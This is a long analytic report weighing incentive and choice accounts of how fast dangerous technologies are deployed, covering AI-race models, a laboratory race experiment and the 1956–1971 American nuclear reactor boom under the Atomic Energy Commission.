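# Competition and caution in the deployment of transformative technologies: the historical evidence

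## What the question asks, and the two main answers

Deployment means putting a technology into real use, as when a reactor begins to supply the grid, an airliner carries its first paying passengers, or a doctor prescribes a new drug. It comes after invention and development, sometimes by many years. The people who control a powerful and dangerous technology must decide how much testing is enough, often while others are working on the same thing. Scholars disagree about how much freedom they have in deciding. According to the incentive account, rivalry and profit largely determine which technologies come into use and when, whatever individuals prefer. According to the choice account, decisions, norms and laws can change the speed and form of deployment even against strong incentives.

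In this report, competitive pressure is what someone expects to lose to a rival by going slower, whether sales, prestige, priority or power. A technology race is a contest in which a large part of the reward comes from being earlier than a rival, so plenty of ordinary competition is not a race. Caution means giving up something of value by accepting a delay, test, limit or cancellation in order to reduce harm. A company that drops a product because nobody would buy it has not shown caution, because it gives up nothing of value.

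The kind of rival also matters. Firms compete for customers, and a slow firm loses sales, but firms in one country answer to the same government, which can slow all of them at once. States compete for power and security, and no authority above them can slow them all. Scientists compete for priority, the credit for being first, which a runner-up usually does not share. But they also depend on the good opinion of a fairly small group of colleagues, who can withhold it from someone who rushes. An argument that holds for firms may fail for states or scientists, yet writers on both sides switch among the three rather freely.

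### The incentive account

The bluntest recent statement is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

Barnett and colleagues start their argument from the order of inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, so technologies arrive in a sequence that no one chose. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention tends to follow quickly, and often more than once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Societies without contact also converged. In 1519 Hernán Cortés found irrigation, street grids, currency and a tax bureaucracy in an Aztec civilisation that had developed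 apart from his own for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies eventually find.

They then turn to attempts to control technology. They grant that governments have held back nuclear power, but say this was only because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams provided energy at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop the spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. A generation of abstention from human cloning is weak evidence that control works, because cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that efforts to prevent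 a technology's development will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They include AI in this class because a nation that declined it would fall far behind the others.

Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence about rivalry than it first seems. Hall and Héroult did not know of each other, so neither can have hurried because of the other. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray are a better example of a race, because their lawyers filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876 and Bell got the patent. But even without Bell, the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time. These cases show that stopping one inventor seldom stops an invention. They do not show how quickly people then put it to use, which the account needs a mechanism to explain.

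The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed one in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change more than people steer technology. He restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In his account, any group can ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and grows richer or better armed, the first group must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to the adopter. This can happen without anyone wanting it and without constant war, because leaders see what happens to weak states and modernise in advance. Dafoe thinks this explains why historians who study single decisions find people choosing, while those who study centuries find trends that no one chose. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad make the related argument that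 competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed adoption, because a state that lags is open to attack or coercion.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. That lasted roughly two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade, and promised to come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Dafoe reads this as a real choice by the Japanese, which lasted as long as stronger powers left them alone.

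The case illustrates the mechanism clearly, but it also shows how little we can infer from the mechanism about timing. The island went without guns for two hundred years. It could hold out longer than a state on the Asian steppe, and Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era. A theory of which societies survive in the end can be right and still be almost no help in predicting whether a manufacturer will spend another year on tests.

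### The choice account

The same Japanese firearms ban appears in the largest collection of evidence for the other side. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has been listing technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built although they looked promising. Maas counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis, and described a few dozen in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

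By the definition above, much of the list is not caution. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme. Maas acknowledges this mixture, and finds that concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure drove the decision in only a few cases. He still thinks the record of restraint is better than we would predict from rational self-interest, and better than people expected at the time.

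The weapons programmes are the strongest evidence against Barnett and colleagues, who call nuclear weapons the "true test" of whether humanity can control a technology with no substitute. Nobody prevented the bomb, but most governments that seriously considered building one ended up without it, even though they had rivals too. Some were protected by an ally's weapons or could not afford their own, so the count overstates how many gave up something they badly wanted. Even after a large allowance for those cases, the record is hard to reconcile with a theory in which overwhelming military advantage decides whether governments build a weapon.

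The research group AI Impacts chose its cases more narrowly, looking for technologies so valuable that someone should have been tempted to pursue them, and asked why people held back. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Rick Korzekwa, draws lessons from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger on solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa gives most weight to social norms, especially where enforceable rules back them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators could be fined, lose its standing in medicine and perhaps go out of business.

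Korzekwa also describes the incentives of gatekeepers, bodies whose permission someone needs before using a technology. The public blames regulators who approve something that goes wrong, gives them little credit when an approval goes well, and rarely holds them to account for refusing something good. The choice account therefore does not depend on unusually virtuous people, because a regulator with nothing to gain from speed will slow a technology down out of self-interest. These incentives do not ensure that regulators slow the right technologies, and Korzekwa thinks the present nuclear rules are a grave mistake.

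### Where the two accounts meet

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the Mechanize essay claim by claim. Drago also has a commercial stake, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models aligned to individual users. His best historical example is the wheel. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys and built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but used no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push a cart or wheelbarrow, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded packs onto the animals' backs. Whatever the reason, Mesoamerican peoples knew about a useful invention and did not use it for its most obvious purpose.

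Drago's other main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors funded wind and solar power until both could match fossil fuels on cost. The example fits the Mechanize argument better than Drago acknowledges. If control is easy where substitutes exist, building a substitute is a way of gaining control. Dafoe calls such steering a very important idea but doubts that it can work often, because someone has to identify two workable paths and predict where each leads before the market settles on one.

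The most damaging objection is logical. Drago points out that Barnett and colleagues begin with technologies in general and end with only those that give a decisive advantage. If the only sign of a decisive advantage is that nobody managed to resist the technology, no case could count against them, because any technology people held back would be classed as not decisive. Drago also insists that people who speed up a harmful technology remain responsible for it, whatever their incentives. This moral claim may well be true, but it does not help determine how strong the incentives are.

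*Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong post by senyakk, takes a middle position. It accepts that humanity will reach full automation unless civilisation collapses, but treats "where, how fast, and for whose benefit a technology is deployed" as open questions, which it says the technology's owners currently decide for everyone else. As an early example of a long gap between invention and use, the post cites the navigable submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620. Almost two centuries passed before anyone used such a vessel in combat, though the delay was due to missing engineering rather than restraint.

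Barnett and colleagues concede much of this when they write, "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible". They treat delay as a detail because they expect the technology to be used eventually. But delay is central to a question about the speed of deployment.

Invention and deployment are not entirely separate, though. Korzekwa notes that the cost of a technology usually falls as a power law of the total number of units built so far. A country that builds few units therefore learns little and its costs stay high, which gives it a reason to build even fewer. Korzekwa thinks this happened with nuclear power, where regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants from around 1970 and so slowed the fall in costs. In many places, nuclear plants still cannot compete with other sources of electricity. *Are technologies inevitable* also describes designs that get ahead for highly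 contingent reasons and then keep winning because they are ahead, though it allows that only a small part of the range of possible technologies may be useful.

### Testing a case: solar geoengineering

In practice, the two accounts differ over degree: how long people held back, what they gave up by doing so, and how strong their rival was. To compare cases, one has to ask of each whether moving fast brought a gain and to whom, whether anyone at the time proposed a slower course, and what the people in charge decided and the reason they gave. The gain should be the one people expected beforehand. Otherwise Drago's objection returns, and every refusal shows that the gain was small. The slower course should come from records of the period, because one can always be invented in hindsight.

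Solar geoengineering is a useful test case. The best-known proposal is to spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. On those figures, the whole world appears to have resisted an enormous incentive to use it.

Deploying quickly would have benefited the world, but it is much less clear that it would have benefited any particular actor. Cooling reaches every country, including those that contributed nothing, and no company can charge for it. Korzekwa regards this as the biggest reason to doubt that the three AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation, because a benefit that nobody can capture is a weak incentive, and the real incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Even so,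 a country that received just 1 per cent of the benefit would gain $10 billion to $100 billion a year, which alone would cover the highest cost estimate. But no rival could take that gain away by moving first, because the slower country would get the cooling free. So there was a substantial incentive but hardly any competitive pressure. There was also little to lose by waiting, because the method works within months to years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed it.

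The lack of research is harder to explain. The slower course prevailed from the start. Advocacy groups opposed even small experiments, the UN's climate science panel did not recommend the approach, and only a minority of climate scientists supported studying it. The actors with the most to gain said they held back because there was too little research into feasibility and safety. Korzekwa observes that this reason is circular, because opponents stopped the experiments that would have produced the evidence on safety. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. This is good evidence that a small scientific community can hold back a line of research, and that one prominent member can end that restraint. We can learn very little from it about whether such a norm would survive a race, because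 nobody was racing to develop the technology.

### Two traps

Reasoning from cases like these can mislead if the cases are poorly chosen. Maas warns on Verfassungsblog that people remember the dangerous weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while cancelled projects become obscure footnotes. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas borrows an example from Benjamin Breen. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet high at what is now Peshawar, taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning fires eventually destroyed them completely, so a count of surviving monuments would miss them.

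The bias also runs the other way. Maas and AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, just as Barnett and colleagues searched for failed bans. None of them counted all attempts to hold a technology back, so the 160 cases of restraint would not give a success rate even if all of them were valid.

The other trap is that nobody can observe what would have happened if the rival had not existed, or if the cautious people had lost the argument. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to taste, saying that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries were also poor. Dafoe suspects that people often overstate claims of this kind, and that costs and benefits would usually have led to the same technology anyway. Restraint raises the same difficulty, since a project cancelled as too dangerous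 might have failed on its own a year later. The nearest thing to a remedy is to compare places that faced the same technology at the same time and treated it differently, as France and Italy did with nuclear power.

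## What a race model and a laboratory race predict

In a model, a theorist can remove the rival, which no historian can do, or change the number of rivals or their hostility to each other while holding everything else constant. An experimenter can, in principle, do the same with real people. How far the results apply to reactors or medicines depends on what the model or experiment left out.

### The race to the precipice

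In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model that later work on technology races still uses as a reference point. They had artificial intelligence in mind, but meant the model to apply to other races too. Each of n teams has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's technology then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

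A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

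Suppose two teams know each other's capability. Team A has 1.0, team B has 0.8, and hostility is 0.5. If both take full precautions, A scores 0 and B scores −0.2, so A wins safely and gets 1, while B gets 0.5. But if B cuts its safety to 0.79, it scores 0.01 and wins, with an expected payoff of 0.79. A can retake the lead by cutting its own safety to 0.98, which only slightly lowers its expected payoff from 1. B then cuts its safety again, and A does the same.

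The cutting stops when A reaches 0.4. To overtake A, B would have to cut to just below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. If B lets A win, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it no longer gains by cutting. A wins, as it would have with full precautions, but now with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4 and B's from 0.5 to 0.2. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each cut safety because the others do, until all are less safe than any of them wanted.

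If B's capability is lowered to 0.4 and A keeps full safety, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.4 to win. Winning that way is worth less to B than the 0.5 it gets if A succeeds safely, so neither team has a motive to cut safety. In general, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1. Less hostility therefore has the same effect as a longer lead. With the original capabilities and hostility lowered to 0.25, A would settle at a safety level of 0.8, leaving a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

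### What more knowledge and more teams do

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. In the second case, suppose one of n teams cuts its safety s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is the hostility between teams. But one time in n it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the danger. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if µ is at least en. More hostility or more teams therefore means less safety.

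These are the chances of disaster that follow from their formulas for some sample values:

| Teams | Maximum capability (µ) | Hostility (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

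Ignorance never makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but the last two rows contain an exception. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a race of five than a race of two.

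In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off.

The finding about information is less secure. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) finds that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, or harder if they learn they are close. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gets nearly the opposite of Armstrong's result. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint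 harder to maintain.

The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how hard to race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can also use that knowledge to catch a rival breaking an informal agreement. Most rivals in the historical cases dealt with each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point.

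Fudenberg and Koh also find that the risk of disaster can restrain competing firms. In their model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk they may either race or hold back, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. This restraint depends on the firms knowing how large the risk is and expecting to suffer from a disaster themselves.

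### When competition rewards safety

Drug companies, like AI companies, profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that this is because drug makers bear more of the cost of their own failures than AI companies do, through regulators, courts and lost customers. All three worked at OpenAI, an AI company with an interest in the conclusion.

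For the market alone to make a company invest in safety, the company has to know how safe its product is, and customers have to be able to find out, care, and pay less for a dangerous product. The company must also expect to stay in business long enough for a bad reputation to hurt it. Liability law adds the cost of compensating victims, and regulation either forbids the unsafe option or makes it expensive. Competition can then produce a race to the top, in which rivals each raise safety because customers, regulators or peers reward it.

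A penalty can reverse the incentive to be careless without weakening competition or changing firms' motives. Suppose two firms earn 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets to market first and earns 4, while the careful firm earns 0. Each firm therefore earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. Now suppose the courts take 2 from any careless firm. A careless firm then earns 2 against a careful rival and loses 1 against a careless one, which is less than the 3 and 0 it would get by being careful. Each firm now does better by being careful, whatever it expects the other to do.

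Askell and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold well for AI, and their reasons apply to other technologies too. Passengers cannot inspect aviation software. A car with faulty brakes may injure a pedestrian who never bought it. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost many times that. If one product puts a company years ahead, customers and courts may react too late to influence the company.

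Industries that try to police themselves have had mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear operators' inspection body, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

They also question whether being first is always worth much. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clear. Where those advantages outweigh the leader's, competition may be intense without being a technology race, and companies have less reason to cut back on safety.

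### Too fast without a race

Removing the rival would not necessarily make firms patient. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) describe an economy in which a single representative firm in each sector decides when to switch from an old technology to a new one. That firm has no competitor and keeps everything the sector produces. The new technology improves faster, but nobody knows at first whether it will turn out to have disastrous uses. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If one does happen, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Waiting is valuable because it lets people learn more before they commit.

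The firm compares the extra output it would get now with its expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the firm is to be stuck with the technology, and how much damage would follow. A planner acting for society would make the same comparison but count all the damage, whereas the firm counts only the part it bears. As long as some of the damage falls on other people, the firm switches too early. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

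In their numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20 per cent, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. Adoption that is best for society takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. In a sector where the damage would be four times output but the firm would bear only half of it, their formula implies that, at the lower growth rate, the firm would switch after about 29 years and a planner acting for society after about 40, a gap that owes nothing to competition.

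The precise dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, and that faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse. Their basic point does not depend on the numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage has a reason to hurry even when no rival is trying to catch up, so a hasty deployment is not in itself evidence of a race.

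Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two causes by modelling three competing AI companies and comparing the risk when they race with the risk under a common speed rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than nine-tenths of the gap between these risks if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 69 per cent of the gap if that chance is 25 per cent.

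Those shares depend on which cause one removes first, and averaging over both orders lowers them to 65 and 44 per cent. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at a speed assumed in advance, so the figures illustrate how large the two causes could be rather than measure them. Gan finds that one company slowing down achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals slow only part of the way. This bears on the incentive account, which treats individual restraint as largely futile. However, a single government can impose a common rule on the firms under it.

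### A race between paid volunteers

All of this assumes that people follow their incentives closely. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in practice. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe before seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. It earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

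The winner, or each tied player, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reran the game with AI models as players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, they stress that a player who finishes behind never faces this risk, however often that player chose Unsafe.

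Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 61 units at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Always choosing Unsafe is therefore slightly better for both players than always choosing Safe in the lowest-risk group, but much worse in the highest-risk group. Even in the highest-risk group, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe can expect 6.8 units by doing the same and only 5.4 by always choosing Safe.

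Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected more Safe choices at 90 per cent risk than at 60 per cent, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time at 60 per cent risk and 56.4 per cent at 90 per cent risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

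The researchers added the group at 10 per cent risk after the first results surprised them, and its players chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time. This is significantly higher than in the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69 per cent of the added group were South African, against 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent risk, and the difference is not significant in regressions that control for nationality, other personal traits and the pairing of players.

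The findings about rivalry are exploratory, because the researchers chose these analyses after seeing that their predictions had failed. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high just after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. In a separate analysis that accounts for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and falls just short of statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore be a difference between reckless pairs and careful ones.

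The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe in a round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis includes each player's first move, and not significant otherwise. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated relationship is reversed.

Theory does not clearly support the idea that laggards take desperate risks either. In Armstrong's model, a distant second has no motive to cut safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Gambling from behind carries unusually little risk in the laboratory game, because a player who gambles and still loses faces no penalty.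 A manufacturer that rushes out a dangerous product can expect lawsuits even if it comes second.

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that everyone in it had a rival, and the rules of competition were the same in all three groups. Because nobody played alone or for a smaller prize, Fernández Domingos and Han cannot tell how much of the Unsafe play was due to competitive pressure. Unsafe also paid more in every round, so some players may have chosen it simply for the money.

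### What to look for in history

Armstrong's teams and the paid volunteers also face no gatekeeper who could stop them and no customers who might refuse the product, and they cannot negotiate a temporary halt to the work. The experiment leaves out harm to outsiders, since a setback harms only the player who suffers it. In Armstrong's model, a disaster harms everyone in the race, but the model leaves out harm to bystanders. Both settings therefore resemble rival states more than drug companies under a strict regulator.

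If Armstrong's mechanism is the main one, the worst shortcuts should come where hostile rivals are nearly level, and a firm with a comfortable lead should take its time. A leader that rushed would be evidence for Acemoglu and Lensman's explanation, particularly if other people would bear most of the damage. If Askell and colleagues are right, similar rivals should behave differently under different regulators and liability laws. The experiment suggests, more tentatively, that one firm's shortcut will prompt another's, and that warnings about a greater danger may do little to prevent this.

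Letters, minutes and testimony are better evidence than dates for telling these explanations apart, because they can show whether the people in charge were thinking about a rival when they decided. If a firm cuts a test a month after its rival did, the dates alone cannot show whether it was copying the rival or whether both found independently that the test cost more than an accident would.

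## The American reactor boom, 1956 to 1971

A large body of letters, minutes and testimony of this kind survives for American nuclear power, because one federal agency was involved in nearly every decision. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons, and in 1954 also made it responsible for promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. No company could build or run a reactor without the AEC's permission, but the agency lacked a regulator's usual incentives. Korzekwa describes regulators who get little credit for an approval that goes well, whereas a committee of Congress pressed the AEC to show that reactors were getting built.

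Regulation was a small part of the AEC's work. Walker counts 339 regulatory staff among its roughly 7,000 employees in 1964 (*Containing the Atom*, 1992). Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman from 1961 to 1971, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. Walker wrote the book as a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, but he had free access to the records and often harshly criticizes what they show.

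The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, reviewed each proposed reactor separately from the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Most of its members worked at universities and national laboratories and had less to gain than the AEC from a rapid expansion. The committee could advise against a reactor, but only the AEC could reject it.

### A permit against advice

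In the early 1950s there was hardly a market for reactors, and the competition that worried Washington was with other countries. Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's five commissioners, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would drift towards it. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, complained that Britain was pulling ahead as well. In 1956 two of them introduced a bill to make the AEC build six reactors itself, but it narrowly failed. The AEC wanted private industry to build the reactors, so it badly needed private projects to point to.

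That January, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison had asked to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A fast breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, which appealed to people worried about uranium supply, but engineers had much less experience with it than with reactors cooled by ordinary water. The ACRS told the commissioners that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. It also doubted that the group could settle the open questions on its own timetable, and urged the AEC to do more experiments with breeders.

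In June, Lewis Strauss, then the AEC's chairman, told a congressional hearing that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. Murray then revealed the ACRS's doubts to Congress. When the governor of Michigan asked for a copy of the committee's report, the AEC refused. On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010)

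Commissioner Harold Vance explained the majority's reasoning. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," he said. The AEC would normally want reasonable assurance of safety before it issued a construction permit, but getting that assurance might take some time, and waiting "might delay a very important program". Vance thought the chances of answering the safety questions were very good. The permit was also conditional, and the company would have to answer those questions before it could get the second licence it needed to run the reactor.

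This was a gamble on what would be learned later, which is more defensible than ignoring a known danger, but the stated reason for it was the schedule. Murray cast the dissenting vote even though he had talked of a race with the Soviet Union three years earlier, so a commissioner could believe in the race and still oppose hurrying.

The hurry gained very little. After long delays in design, construction and testing, the Enrico Fermi plant received its operating licence in December 1965 and first sent electricity to commercial power lines in August 1966. That October, two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted after pieces of zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers had installed the metal to spread out molten fuel after an accident. The damage stayed inside the plant.

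### General Electric threatens to stop

Private companies were more cautious than the government in these years. Nuclear electricity would cost more than electricity from coal at first, and an American Management Association symposium concluded in 1957 that quick profits were unlikely for a decade. Companies also feared the cost of a serious accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, more than any other American industry could get, and executives still thought it too little.

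General Electric (GE), one of the two leading reactor manufacturers, was then building the Dresden plant in Illinois. Francis McCune, who ran its atomic products division, told the Joint Committee in 1957 that the company would stop work there unless Congress passed a law to cover the risk. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said it would finish its Indian Point reactor but not load the fuel.

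Congress responded that August with the Price-Anderson Act. The government added $500 million of cover to the insurers' $60 million, and the law capped the industry's liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage and he did not want to commit the government to unlimited payments. Walker and Wellock judge the law "largely promotional in motivation", although it also assured victims of compensation that a bankrupt utility could not have paid.

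The threat runs against the incentive account. GE had a rival in Westinghouse, yet it was prepared to abandon a half-built reactor if it had to carry the risk of a disaster. Askell and colleagues argue that liability can make competing firms careful, and it was apparently about to do so here. Congress removed that restraint, so GE would bear less of the damage from a disaster, which is the motive for haste in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. McCune may have been bluffing, as the company had an obvious interest in getting the law passed.

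In *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) estimate that the liability limit was worth at least as much to the industry up to 2005 as everything the AEC spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. They call such estimates highly uncertain.

Anderson, who was angry about the Detroit permit, used the same law to tighten the AEC's procedures. The ACRS now had to review every application, its advice had to be public, and the AEC had to hold a public hearing on each reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

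### The sales race

Even with this help, business was slow. In 1962 only 14 American power reactors were running or under construction. Then Westinghouse sold two large ones within two months, a 550-megawatt plant in Connecticut and a 375-megawatt plant in California. The biggest reactors then running produced about 200 megawatts. GE's most recent order, from 1961, was for a plant at Bodega Bay in California, and local opposition threatened that project.

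GE responded in 1963 by offering to build the entire 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant for Jersey Central Power and Light, and to obtain the permits, for a fixed price of $66 million. The industry called this a turnkey contract, because the utility had only to turn the key. GE beat Westinghouse and the makers of coal plants. It expected to lose money on the deal, but hoped to use the plant to persuade other utilities that nuclear power was cheap.

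Seaborg told President Johnson that Oyster Creek was an "economic breakthrough". Philip Sporn, a former president of one of the country's largest power companies, was more careful. He told the Joint Committee that the plant's price reflected unusually fierce competition between two manufacturers, and that GE had never built such a plant and had based the price on extrapolation.

Westinghouse soon offered turnkey contracts too, and the two firms sold twelve more plants in three years. GE stopped offering turnkey contracts in June 1966, and Westinghouse again followed. *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024) puts their combined losses at about a billion dollars.

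GE's prices also pushed utilities towards bigger reactors. GE quoted $45.6 million for a 300-megawatt plant and $103 million for a 1,000-megawatt plant, or $152 and $103 per kilowatt of capacity. The company assumed that large plants would be cheaper per unit of output, as large steam turbines had been, and that engineers would get better at building reactors with practice. It gave less thought to a third lesson from its turbine business, that bigger machines can develop faults that never appeared in smaller ones.

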